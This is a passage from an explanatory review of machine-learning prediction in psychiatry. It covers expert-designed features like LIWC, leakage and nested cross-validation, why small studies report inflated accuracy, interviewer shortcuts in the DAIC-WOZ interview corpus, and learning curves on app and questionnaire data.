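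The atlas builds in anatomists' views of the boundaries between regions. Researchers also have reason to look at particular regions. Song and colleagues, for instance, cite evidence that the hippocampus and thalamus are smaller in depression. But reducing a region to its volume discards its shape and internal pattern. If an illness affects half of one region and half of its neighbour, both volumes dilute the change.

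Functional connectivity has no single designer. Researchers average the activity signal within each region at each moment of a scan, then calculate the correlation between every pair of regions. For regions with signals *a* and *b* at times *t*, it is:

*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*b*ₜ − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ₜ − *b̄*)²]

A value of *r* near 1 means that the two signals rise and fall together. Using *r* as a feature assumes that this overall agreement is what matters. Shuffling the time points of the scan in the same way for both regions would leave *r* unchanged, so it cannot show which region's activity changed first or whether the relationship shifted halfway through the scan.

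Features designed by experts can be numerous. Measuring connectivity among 100 brain regions gives 4,950 correlations, far more than the number of people in most studies, so a model that uses all of them still needs a strong penalty.

### Choosing features before seeing the labels

Suppose researchers have transcripts from 150 people and a list of 50 negative-emotion words. If they use least squares to fit a separate weight for each word, the expected excess error is 50/99, or 51% of the noise variance, assuming Gaussian features. Adding the words up into a single count leaves one weight to estimate and reduces the excess error from variance to 1/148, or 0.7% of the noise variance.

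The single count gives all 50 words the same weight, which causes bias if "hopeless" is a stronger sign of depression than "annoyed". Even so, the count predicts better unless the bias exceeds about half of the noise variance. If the words together explain 20% of the variance in the outcome, the bias cannot exceed a quarter of the noise variance, so the count predicts better. Ridge regression on the separate words would come closer to the count's accuracy, because its penalty also restricts the weights.

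The gain is possible because whoever wrote the list, perhaps using thousands of other texts, did so without seeing these 150 people's diagnoses. A poorly chosen list adds bias, but the list cannot have been fitted to chance patterns in those diagnoses.

This protection disappears when experts choose features after looking at the same data. If a study measures 1,000 features, all unrelated to the diagnosis, in the same number of people as before, the ten most strongly correlated with the diagnosis will typically each have a correlation of about 0.21 or more, positive or negative, by chance. Together they will appear to explain more than a third of the variance, although they explain none of it in new people.

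Cross-validating a model that uses only those ten features does not reveal the problem, because the researchers selected the features using data from the people in each test group. They would have to repeat the selection within each training group. An expert who studies plots of all 150 people and drops the measures that "don't work" causes the same leakage as an automatic search, and may not record how many measures they tried.

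Reusing datasets creates a less obvious version of this problem. Eyben and colleagues sensibly favoured features that had worked in earlier studies. But so many speech studies reuse DAIC-WOZ that a feature's earlier success may come partly from the same people the next study tests it on.

### What expert design costs

Designing features takes a long time. LIWC has been through several versions since the 1990s, and eGeMAPS drew on decades of voice research. Despite LIWC's wide use, Hunter and Grant found in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that direct evaluations of its claims came almost exclusively from its originators and proponents and had a narrow focus.

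Licences restrict who can use or improve some features. In March 2023, LIWC apparently charged academics €155.95 for three years or €65.95 for one, but the conditions probably matter more than the price. LIWC's *End User License Agreement* forbids academic users to redistribute or modify the program's components, make derivative works, or collaborate with commercial organisations. LIWC's *Buy Now* page says that non-profits, government agencies and research institutes outside universities need a commercial licence. A university group could therefore build a depression model with LIWC that a public health service could not run under the same licence. eGeMAPS, by contrast, is open to inspection because its authors released an open-source implementation.

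Features made for one language do not transfer easily to another. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, found that LIWC's English word lists covered about 96% of the words in two sets of English interviews. The Chinese lists covered only 72% to 83% of the words in three Chinese corpora and had 86 to 91 categories, compared with 114 or 115 in English. Translating the text instead causes other problems. *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset of Chinese social-media posts about mental health, includes scores from Chinese LIWC on the original posts and from English LIWC on machine translations. The paper warns against treating the English scores as an independent replication of the Chinese ones, since the categories and word coverage differ.

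Brain measures depend on the software that produces them. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, processed the same 30 scans with three versions of FreeSurfer, on two makes of computer and under two Mac operating systems. They found significant differences in volume and cortical thickness. *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems* then held the software version constant and found that the operating system's libraries could change the results from FreeSurfer and FSL, another widely used package, and to some extent those from a third package, CIVET. Those versions are now old, but the risk remains for any study that processes patients' scans on one system and controls' scans on another, because a model could learn to recognise the system.

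Even with the same software, researchers can compute features in many defensible ways. For functional connectivity, they might consider three atlases, two corrections for head movement, two frequency filters and two kinds of correlation. That makes 24 versions of the features from the same scans, and reporting only the version that predicts best is another way of choosing features after seeing the labels. A standard feature set, such as eGeMAPS for voice, leaves fewer choices. Eyben and colleagues proposed it partly because research groups were measuring overlapping sets of features with settings that other groups often could not determine.

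### Replacing LIWC with imitations

If adding LIWC improves a model, the improvement might come from what each person said or simply from having extra columns of a certain shape. Yeh and colleagues designed their July 2026 study to separate these explanations. One co-author, Ryan Boyd, had also helped to develop LIWC-22. The study used five corpora:

| Corpus | Language and setting | People | Depressed | Basis of label |
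|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | 189 | 56 | PHQ-8 questionnaire |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | 275 | 66 | PHQ-8 questionnaire |
| EATD | Chinese, speaking tasks | 162 | 30 | Self-rating scale |
| MODMA | Chinese, clinical recordings | 52 | 23 | Diagnosis |
| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | 99 | 85 | Clinical rating scale |

By these pooled labels, the depressed share of DAIC-WOZ is 30%, nearer one in three than one in five.

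Yeh and colleagues added LIWC to models that already used embeddings from pretrained networks. One version, the "projected" model, combined embeddings of the speech and of the transcript with a 91-number compression of the speech embedding. The other used WhiSPA, a speech network whose training had aligned it with the meaning and psychological content of what people say. In each model, the researchers compared real LIWC scores with no LIWC scores and with three substitutes:

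- **Rotated:** They replaced the named categories with principal components, which keep nearly all the information but mix the categories together.
- **Shuffled:** They gave each person a real LIWC profile drawn at random from the training data, which broke the link between the profile and that person's label.
- **Random:** They drew each score separately from its observed values, which also broke the relationships between categories.

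They generated the shuffled and random versions 30 times for each split of the data. They trained logistic regression and linear support vector machines in ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation and scored them by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over the depressed and non-depressed groups. The table gives the eight comparisons they specified in advance. Positive differences favour real LIWC, and *q* is the *p*-value corrected for the eight comparisons.

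| Model and comparison | Difference in macro-F1 (95% interval) | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected, no LIWC | 0.002 (−0.004 to 0.008) | 0.563 | 0.750 |
| Projected, rotated | 0.009 (−0.001 to 0.019) | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Projected, shuffled | 0.008 (0.005 to 0.011) | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| Projected, random | 0.006 (0.003 to 0.010) | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| WhiSPA, no LIWC | −0.008 (−0.021 to 0.010) | 0.438 | 0.700 |
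| WhiSPA, rotated | 0.024 (0.003 to 0.056) | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| WhiSPA, shuffled | −0.001 (−0.019 to 0.021) | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| WhiSPA, random | −0.003 (−0.021 to 0.022) | 0.750 | 0.857 |

None of the eight survived correction, but the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold however large the effect was. The researchers averaged the results within each corpus and tested the five resulting differences. If LIWC had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Even when all five have the same sign, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

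The sizes of the differences are therefore more informative than the *p*-values. In the projected model, real LIWC beat the shuffled and random versions in all five corpora, which suggests it carried a little information about the participants. But the gain over using no LIWC was only 0.002. Shuffled LIWC made the model about 0.006 worse than no LIWC, so the information in the real scores did little more than offset the harm from adding features. Leaving out the 91-number compression gave almost the same gain, 0.003.

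With WhiSPA, LIWC raised macro-F1 by 0.026 in E-DAIC but lowered it in the other four corpora. The largest average difference was against rotated LIWC, and it came mostly from a gap of 0.084 in DAIC-WOZ. This difference also does not show that the category names matter. An unpenalised linear model can undo a rotation, so the penalty, feature scaling or lost components could have caused the gap.

Yeh and colleagues also shuffled the transcript embeddings to check that the procedure could produce larger differences. Real embeddings beat shuffled ones by 0.082, about ten times the corresponding LIWC difference in the projected model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction either. The study provides evidence against a large, consistent benefit from adding LIWC to these embeddings, though a small benefit remains possible. It did not test whether LIWC helps fine-tuned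 networks or models that follow a conversation turn by turn.

### Whether named features make a model interpretable

Researchers often defend hand-crafted features by arguing that people can understand the resulting model. A positive weight on "negative emotion" is easier to interpret than one on the 300th number of an embedding. But the feature's name describes what its designers meant to measure, and the score may count "mad for her" as negative emotion or miss "not happy".

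A feature's weight is also harder to interpret when features overlap. LIWC, for example, also counts every anger word as a negative-emotion word. In a model with both features, the weight on negative emotion describes the effect of using more negative words while the share of anger words stays the same. Ridge and the lasso treat overlapping features differently, so the choice of penalty can change the apparent explanation without changing the predictions much.

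The relationships can also vary from one corpus to another. Yeh and colleagues measured how much the depressed and non-depressed groups differed in each category, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that depressed people used more of these words:

| Category | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC | EATD | MODMA | PDCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Sadness | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.23 |
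| Positive emotion | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.49 |
| Negation | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

The best-known sign of depression in language, frequent use of "I", appears in the two English corpora but not in the three Chinese ones. This may be due to language, but the corpora also differ in setting, labels and length. Many of the differences in results could also be due to chance, because the typical EATD transcript has only 68 words or word segments and PDCH has only 14 people in its non-depressed group. Still, treating the DAIC-WOZ weights as facts about depression would have led to wrong conclusions about several of the other corpora.

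Negation was more common among depressed people in all five corpora, by nearly a standard deviation in MODMA. Misreading "not happy" as positive could therefore make their positive-emotion scores too high, although the study did not test this.

Some expert-defined features are hard to interpret too. eGeMAPS includes coefficients that summarise the shape of the sound spectrum and mean little to most clinicians, and nobody can take in 4,950 connectivity weights at once.

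Named features make it easier to check a prediction. LIWC always gives the same transcript the same scores, and a clinician who sees a surprising result can look in the transcript for the words behind it. If "happy" raised a patient's positive-emotion score, the clinician can see that the patient said "not happy" and disregard the score. This helps find errors in individual cases, but it does not establish that the model's weights describe how depression affects language.

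## Why small studies report accuracy that larger studies do not reproduce

Models that predict psychiatric diagnoses have often been less accurate in larger studies. In 2018, 49 teams competed to distinguish people with depression from healthy controls using structural brain scans. The dataset covered 2,240 people, and accuracy on a large independent test set ranged from 60% to 65%. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the 80% or more reported in many smaller studies.

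Other disorders show the same pattern. *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry* (Cearns, Hahn and Baune, 2019) cites Neuhaus and Popescu's finding that studies with larger samples tended to have lower balanced accuracy, with correlations of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). These correlations are modest (at −0.34, sample size accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy), but more training data should normally not make a model worse. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016) reports that among studies that used structural scans to detect schizophrenia, some small ones reached 90% accuracy or more, while the best accuracy fell below 70% once there were over 150 people per group.

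Small studies can report accuracy that larger studies do not reproduce for four reasons: chance in small test sets, selection of the best results, leakage, and samples whose members are more alike than patients in general. A model tested on an unusually uniform sample may be as accurate as reported, but only for similar patients. The other three causes make the reported accuracy wrong even for people like those in the study.

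### Chance in small test sets

If a model's true accuracy is *a* and researchers test it on *n* people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

standard error = √[*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*]

The table applies this to a model with a true accuracy of 61%. The last column shows the highest accuracy expected if 20 research groups each tested such a model on a different set of people.

| People tested | Standard error | Range of about 95% of results | Expected best of 20 tests |
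|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 40–82% | 81% |
| 100 | 5 points | 51–71% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 58–64% | 64% |

Flint and colleagues checked this on real scans from the competition. They balanced the dataset to 934 patients and 934 controls and trained a linear support vector machine on 58,255 measurements of grey matter. Its accuracy was 61%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 people and ran leave-one-out cross-validation in each. Accuracy in samples of 20 ranged from 10% to 95%. For samples of 100, the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75%, but its results section gives a range of 35% to 81%. The standard deviations were 15 points for samples of 20 and 6 points for samples of 100. Both are slightly higher than the table's figures, probably because the model also changed from sample to sample.

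Cross-validation uses the same people for training and testing, so Flint and colleagues also varied the sizes of the training and test sets separately. When they trained one model on 1,254 people and tested it on random groups of 20, accuracy still ranged from 35% to 95%. When they trained models on only 100 people but tested them on 300, it ranged from 51% to 70%. The second design gave a much more reliable estimate with less than a third as many people. A large test set therefore makes the estimate more reliable even when the model is trained on a small sample, and a large training set does little to make up for a small test set.

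The spread did not depend on the type of model. It also appeared in 48 other versions of the analysis, including some that used random forests and nonlinear support vector machines, and with a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans.

In the study, test sets of 100 people gave an accuracy of 70% or more 13% of the time, but if the true accuracy were 61%, chance alone would produce such results only about 4% of the time. All the test sets came from a single pool of 300 people, who may have been easier to classify than average. If so, even 300 people were too few to estimate the accuracy to within a few percentage points.

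Small test sets are just as unreliable for comparing models. Suppose a linear model and a deep network are equally accurate but disagree about 20 of 100 test people. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about 4.5 points, so one of them will often appear to lead by 5 points or more. *Development and Internal Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (2026), a study of self-injury among adolescents with depression, reported an AUC of 0.68 for a random forest using many kinds of data and 0.70 for logistic regression using suicidal thoughts alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.08 in favour of logistic regression to 0.04 in favour of the forest, so either model could be the better one.

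### Selecting the best result

Chance is as likely to lower a small study's measured accuracy as to raise it, so it inflates the average reported accuracy only when better results are more likely to be reported. Researchers may choose not to publish a disappointing result, journals may reject it, or a group may try several models and report only the best.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, wrote this process as an equation:

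measured accuracy = *A* + *αn*^*β* + *w*

Here *n* is the study's sample size and *A* is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. Both *α* and *β* are negative, so the second term is a shortfall that shrinks as *n* grows. The last term, *w*, is a random error whose standard deviation is proportional to 1/√*n*. Its mean is also proportional to 1/√*n*, and is positive because researchers adjust their models after seeing test results and so overfit the test data. Researchers publish a result only if the measured accuracy exceeds a threshold.

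The table below uses one of the paper's simulated settings, in which *A* is 78%, and adds a publication threshold of 80%.

| | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72% | 77% |
| Average measured accuracy | 78% | 79% |
| Average published accuracy | 85% | 81% |

The true learning curve rises by five points, but the published one falls by four, so readers would conclude that the models got worse with more data.

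Saidi and colleagues also estimated *A* from published accuracies. For distinguishing people with schizophrenia from controls using brain scans, they estimated a limit of 73% (95% interval 70% to 81%). A separate study of 1,100 people had reported 80%, which is inside the interval. For autism, they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%, which is below the interval. The method assumes that all the studies in a field lie on one learning curve, and the autism result suggests that it can leave much of the overestimate in published accuracies uncorrected.

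Standard tests for publication bias may miss inflated accuracy. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* (2021) pooled 66 machine-learning results and found signs of bias among the smaller samples. A common correction removed two results and lowered the pooled odds ratio only from 18.1 to 17.2. This correction addresses only results missing from the literature, so it cannot detect inflated accuracy in published studies.

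Selection can also happen inside one study. Many programs use random numbers to split the data or set a network's starting weights, and a number called the seed determines those random numbers. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that detected depression from audio recordings and found that only one had averaged its results over several seeds. When they ran the same simple classifier with 50 seeds, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%. A researcher who tried a few seeds and kept the best could report accuracy many points higher without improving the model.

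### Leakage and nested cross-validation

Leakage raises measured accuracy even when researchers publish every result. A common cause is selecting features before splitting the data, as in the earlier example with 1,000 useless features.

Cearns and colleagues simulated a dataset with 500 people and 3,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. They chose features with a lasso-penalised logistic regression on the whole dataset, then tested a linear support vector machine by ten-fold cross-validation, which gave an AUC of 0.999. When they instead selected features within each training fold, the AUC fell to 0.502, about chance level. The model was linear and penalised in both cases, so neither property protects against leakage of test data into training. Simpler steps can also cause leakage, such as filling in missing answers with averages that include the test group.

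Tuning causes a similar problem. If researchers try 20 penalty strengths by cross-validation and report the accuracy of the best one, they have selected the most favourable of 20 noisy results. Nested cross-validation keeps these choices separate from the final test. With 150 people and five folds, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 30 people as the outer test group.
2. Divide the other 120 into five inner groups of 24. For each penalty strength, select features and train on 96 people, score the model on the remaining 24, and rotate through the inner groups.
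3. Take the penalty with the best average score, then repeat the feature selection and training on all 120 people.
4. Test the resulting model once on the 30 people set aside.
5. Repeat the whole process until each person has been in the outer test group.

The selected features and penalties may differ across the five outer rounds, so the average score estimates how well the whole selection and training procedure works. To get a model for use with patients, the researchers would run that procedure on all 150 people.

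Some recent psychiatric studies do all feature selection, tuning and training inside nested cross-validation. For example, *Development and External Validation of a Prediction Model to Identify Suicide Attempters* (2026) describes a model developed this way on 706 adolescents with depression, using five folds.

Accuracy estimates from nested cross-validation are still imprecise when the test set is small. With 150 people and a true accuracy of 61%, the standard error is about 4 points. Researchers can also still overfit by looking at the outer results, changing the method and starting again. For small samples, Cearns and colleagues suggest trying only a few sets of features and leaving the model's settings at their defaults, so that there are fewer chances to overfit.

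In speech research, leakage often comes from dividing recordings, rather than people, between the training and test sets. A researcher might cut each interview into 15-second clips to get more training examples, then divide the clips at random. Clips of the same person end up in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising the voice.

Sha and colleagues tested how much a classifier benefits when the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data. Their classifier labels each recording according to the most similar ones in the training data. It found 42% of the cases when no speaker appeared in both sets and 60% when speakers could appear in both. Balanced accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, but plain accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, so a reader who looked at plain accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

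They judged that 12 of the 25 audio studies had leakage or a high risk of it. For a few of these, the evidence is indirect, such as training and validation curves that matched suspiciously well. Their tables contain mixed evidence on how much leakage raised accuracy. Average balanced accuracy was about 78% both in the 12 studies with suspected leakage and in the other 13, but four of the five studies that reported 90% or more had suspected leakage.

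### A validation method that favours random forests

Faulty validation can also make a flexible model appear to beat a linear one. Many studies of suicide risk validated random forests with the optimism-corrected bootstrap, which uses all the data for both training and testing and then subtracts an estimate of the overfitting.

The researchers train a model on all participants and measure its performance on the same people. They then draw a bootstrap sample, which is as large as the original but may include some people more than once. They train a second model on this sample and measure how much better it does there than on the original dataset. The average gap over many bootstrap samples is the "optimism", which they subtract from the first model's performance.

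The correction can fail because the second model is tested partly on people it was trained on. On average, a bootstrap sample contains 63.2% of the people in the original dataset. Suppose the diagnoses are coin tosses and a very flexible model memorises its training data. It scores 100% on its own training sample. On the original dataset, it is right about the 63.2% of people it has memorised and half of the other 36.8%, or 81.6% in total. The estimated optimism is therefore 18.4 points, and the "corrected" accuracy is 81.6%, although the true figure is 50%. The correction works much better for a logistic regression with few features, which can't memorise individual people in this way.

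*Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance* (Jacobucci, Littlefield and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation and real data to show that this method greatly inflates results for random forests. With proper validation, the study found no advantage for machine learning over linear models.

Huang, Ribeiro and Franklin (2020), in *The Differences Between Individuals Engaging in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Suicide Attempt*, had already published figures that show the effect clearly. They used 33 measures from 954 people to tell those who had attempted suicide from those who had only injured themselves without suicidal intent:

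| Model | AUC by ten-fold cross-validation | AUC by optimism-corrected bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The models perform almost equally under cross-validation, but the forest performs much better under the bootstrap. The study had no later sample to show which estimate was right.

In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on 9.6 million mental-health visits to predict suicide within 90 days, then tested it on 3.8 million later visits. The AUC in the later visits was 0.81, compared with estimates of 0.83 from cross-validation and 0.88 from the corrected bootstrap. The bootstrap estimate was too high even with millions of visits, although only 2,318 of the training visits preceded a suicide. Coley and colleagues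 say their study could not show whether the type of model, the rarity of suicide or the size of the dataset caused the failure, but they favor the explanation that each bootstrap sample overlaps with the original data.

### Samples more uniform than the patient population

A small study can recruit from one clinic and apply strict limits on age, sex and length of illness, but a large study usually has to relax those limits or recruit from several places. Schnack and Kahn argue that this makes patients in large samples harder to classify, because the illness affects different parts of the brain in different people.

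They describe a model's performance by an effect size *d*, the distance between the average outputs for patients and controls divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the outputs in both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, then:

accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a *d* of about 2.56.

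If researchers apply a linear model to a different group of patients, who share only a fraction *f* of the brain differences it relies on, the effect size falls from *d* to *f* × *d*. If the patients share half of the differences, accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, or from 80% to 66%. Schnack and Kahn summarise the loss as about 16 points.

Training on a mixture of the two groups lowers accuracy less. The effect size in the mixed sample is √[(1 + *f*)/2] times what it would be in either group alone, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87% if the groups share half of the differences, and to 82% if they share none. Mixing two kinds of patient therefore cannot explain a drop from above 90% to below 70%. Schnack and Kahn's model also allows for more subgroups, which lower accuracy further, and for more varied healthy brains and noisier measurements. Schnack and Kahn accept that publication bias may also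 contribute.

Flint and colleagues drew their small samples at random from one pool and still got extreme results, so uniform samples are not needed to produce them. Uniformity could still matter in real studies, because a clinic that recruits 40 similar patients is not sampling at random. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by testing a small study's model on many new patients from the same clinic, and then on patients from elsewhere. If accuracy fell sharply at the original clinic, the first result was probably due to chance, selection or leakage. If it held there but fell elsewhere, the first sample was probably too uniform, though a difference between scanners could have the same effect.

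The remedies also differ, because larger test sets and nested cross-validation do not help a model whose accuracy is real but limited to one kind of patient. Cearns and colleagues suggest that researchers might identify clinical subtypes and train a separate model for each. This would keep each training group uniform but divide the available patients into smaller samples.

### Optimism in speech and interview studies

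*Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2022) analysed 59 classifiers that used speech to detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment. Accuracy fell by 4 points for each unit increase in log sample size, or about 9 points for a tenfold increase if the logarithms were natural. The paper attributes this to overfitting and publication bias, and recommends small sets of well-understood features that researchers have validated individually. *Revealing Confounding Biases* (Goria, Polle and colleagues, 2024) identifies reliance on overall performance figures as another problem. For example, if most of the depressed speakers in a dataset were women, a model that recognised women's voices could score well overall.

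Sha and colleagues tried to detect depression in a larger dataset, Bridge2AI, with 833 participants from specialist clinics in the United States. Using 11 acoustic features and keeping each speaker in only one data split, they got a balanced accuracy of about 54% with logistic regression and 51% with a random forest and a support vector machine. Time-series models did no better. These results are evidence against a strong general sign of depression in the voice, but the study used a narrow set of features and speech tasks.

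The interviewer's words in a transcript also carry information about the label. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect depression from only the words of Ellie, the corpus's virtual interviewer. They used Longformer, a pretrained language model for long documents, and a graph network, which links each interview to the words in it. On the 35 interviews in the development set, Longformer reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 from Ellie's words and 0.72 from the participants' words. The graph network reached 0.88 from Ellie's words and 0.85 from the participants'. Combining these two versions of the graph network, and classifying people as depressed only if both versions did, raised the score to 0.90, the highest result from text alone at the time.

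A human operator controlled Ellie and chose from 191 set phrases. If participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie tended to ask follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". The models learned to detect these questions, most of which came in the later part of the interview. Longformer scored 0.84 when Burdisso and colleagues trained it on only the second half of Ellie's words, but 0.60 when they trained it on only the first half.

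The follow-up questions contain information about a person's history. But a model that relies on them has learned how one interviewer reacts to an earlier diagnosis, and it could fail with an interviewer who asks everybody the same questions. It would also be little help in finding undiagnosed people. Several groups had included Ellie's questions as context and reported better results, but some or all of the improvement may have come from this shortcut.

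Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found similar shortcuts in two other datasets. The clearest case was ANDROIDS, a set of recorded interviews with 116 Italian speakers. Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants', even though the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible.

They also tested their DAIC-WOZ models on the 47 interviews in the corpus's separate test set:

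| Model | Words used | Macro-F1, development set | Macro-F1, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Longformer | Participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The graph network's score fell by 0.26 from the development set to the test set with either speaker's words, so the large falls are not specific to the interviewer's words. Watawana and colleagues had tried several versions of each model and kept the one that did best on the development set of 35 people, so each development score is the best of several attempts. With participants' words, the graph network led Longformer by 0.14 on the development set but trailed it by 0.09 on the test set. The test set's 47 interviews are also too few to rank the models reliably, so the test result is better evidence that the development scores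 were too high than that Longformer is the better model.

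## Linear and flexible models on questionnaire, app and health-record data

Questionnaires, app logs and health records cost less to collect than brain scans or recorded interviews. Some of these datasets are large enough for researchers to train the same models on 100 people, then on 1,000 or more, and still have hundreds left for testing.

### An eating-disorder programme with 3,654 users

Zantvoort, Nacke and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of minimal data sets sizes for machine learning predictions*, used data from everyBody, a group of online programmes for preventing eating disorders in Germany. The users were adult women without a full eating disorder. The researchers predicted who would drop out, defined as completing fewer than four of the weekly sessions. About 63% of users dropped out.

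The researchers set aside 731 users for testing and varied the dataset size from 100 to 3,654. Each size includes a notional one-fifth for testing, so a dataset of 300 supplied 240 people for training, but they tested every model on the same 731 users. They repeated the experiment ten times at the smaller sizes, with different random samples.

They also compared six groups of features:

| Feature group | Number of features | Contents | Test AUC, full dataset |
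|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questionnaire | 2 | Weight-concern scores | 0.53 |
| Extended questionnaire | 51 | Symptoms, personality, background, expectations | 0.66 |
| Simple behaviour | 7 | Logins on each day of the first week | 0.72 |
| Extended behaviour | 129 | Detailed daily measures from the first week's logs | 0.77 |
| Selected behaviour | 13 | Weekly totals chosen from earlier research | 0.80 |
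| Mixed | 64 | Selected behaviour and extended questionnaire | 0.81 |

Seven login counts predicted dropout better than 51 questionnaire measures, so the choice of what to measure mattered a great deal.

With datasets of 300 or fewer, the cross-validated AUC exceeded the test AUC by 0.05 on average and by as much as 0.12. With 500 or more, the average gap was 0.02, except for the two weight-concern scores, where it stayed at 0.05. Those two scores were almost useless for predicting dropout, yet in up to 70% of the small-sample runs using them, the best model in cross-validation had a cross-validated AUC above 0.61.

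For the two questionnaire groups, cross-validated AUC fell by an average of 0.03 as datasets grew towards 300. Published studies show the same decline, but here no results had been selected for publication. Tuning is a likely cause, since the researchers kept the best score from a range of model settings and the scores were noisiest in the smallest datasets. In a dataset of 100, each of the ten folds contained eight people, about three of whom had stayed in the programme. The AUC in single folds ranged from 0 to 1.

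Two of the six models, naive Bayes and AdaBoost, are new here. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. AdaBoost is a form of boosting in which each new tree gives more weight to the people earlier trees misclassified. In the table below, the second column shows the average across the six feature groups, and the third shows the bend in the learning curve, after which more data brought much smaller gains.

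| Model | Runs at size 100 that overestimated AUC by 0.10 or more | Size at which the test curve levelled off | Gain in AUC from 750 to 3,654 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 13% | 750 | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 33% | 750 | 2% |
| Support vector machine | 38% | 750 | 3% |
| Random forest | 45% | 1,000 | 2% |
| AdaBoost | 42% | 1,000 | 5% |
| Neural network | 25% | 1,500 | 3% |

The simpler models levelled off first, as bias-variance theory predicts. The second column fits the theory less well, because the neural network's AUC was overestimated less often than logistic regression's. The network had a single hidden layer and used the same hand-crafted features as the other models, so the study did not test deep learning.

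### Thirteen features or 129

Both sets of behaviour features came from users' first week of activity. The 13 selected features summarise the whole week, using measures that had worked in earlier research. The 129 extended features split the activity by day and add less established measures. With data from 100 users, the selected features gave a test AUC 0.08 higher than the extended ones. With all 3,654 users, the advantage shrank to 0.03 and disappeared for logistic regression.

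The effect of extra features followed the same pattern. When the researchers added the 51 questionnaire measures to the 13 selected ones, AUC fell by about 0.02 in datasets of up to 200, stayed the same from 300 to 500, and rose by 0.01 in larger datasets.

These results support careful feature design in small samples, but they do not show that the predictor should be linear. Random forests did best on the 13 selected features and on the mixed group, though AdaBoost sometimes matched or beat them in datasets above 750 to 1,000 users. Logistic regression had its clearest lead on the longest list, the 129 features, where it did best once the dataset exceeded 200 users. It also beat most other models on the extended questionnaire between 200 and 500 users. A penalty can control the many weak weights in a linear model, and a forest can use interactions among a few informative features.

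With 200 users or fewer, the random forest equalled or beat logistic regression on the 129 features, even though logistic regression should have its largest advantage in small samples. Zantvoort and colleagues found logistic regression competitive in almost every setting, which makes it a sensible baseline, but it was not always the best choice for small samples.

These results all come from one group of programmes for women, with no external validation. Dropout also affects login data in ways that a change in symptoms might not.

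### Proposed minimum sample sizes

Zantvoort and colleagues propose samples of at least 500 people to limit overfitting and at least 1,000 to compare simple with complex features. In reviews they cite, the median study of digital mental-health interventions had 155 to 350 people.

Giesemann and colleagues had earlier suggested a sample size of 300, based on dropout from face-to-face psychotherapy. They used eight patient-reported features, and the AUC reached only 0.62 even with 10,000 patients. In the everyBody study, the extended questionnaire gave the same AUC with 300 users. A learning curve can flatten early because the features contain little information, so a plateau at 300 does not mean that 300 people would be enough with better features.

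*Development of medical device software for the screening and assessment of depression*, the protocol for a planned wristband study, builds on 241 datasets from 86 people. Boosted trees detected depression in these data with 76% accuracy. From a learning curve, the researchers estimated that about 500 datasets would raise accuracy to roughly 90%. That estimate extends the curve to about twice the data they had, and several datasets from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

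A minimum sample size given as a total number of people also doesn't account for how common the outcome is. In the everyBody study, 500 users included about 185 who stayed in the programme, which was a smaller group than those who dropped out. If 5% of people had the outcome, a study would need about 3,700 people to include 185 cases. For an outcome as rare as a suicide attempt after a clinic visit, a study would need tens of thousands of visits to include that many.

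### Suicide risk in millions of health records

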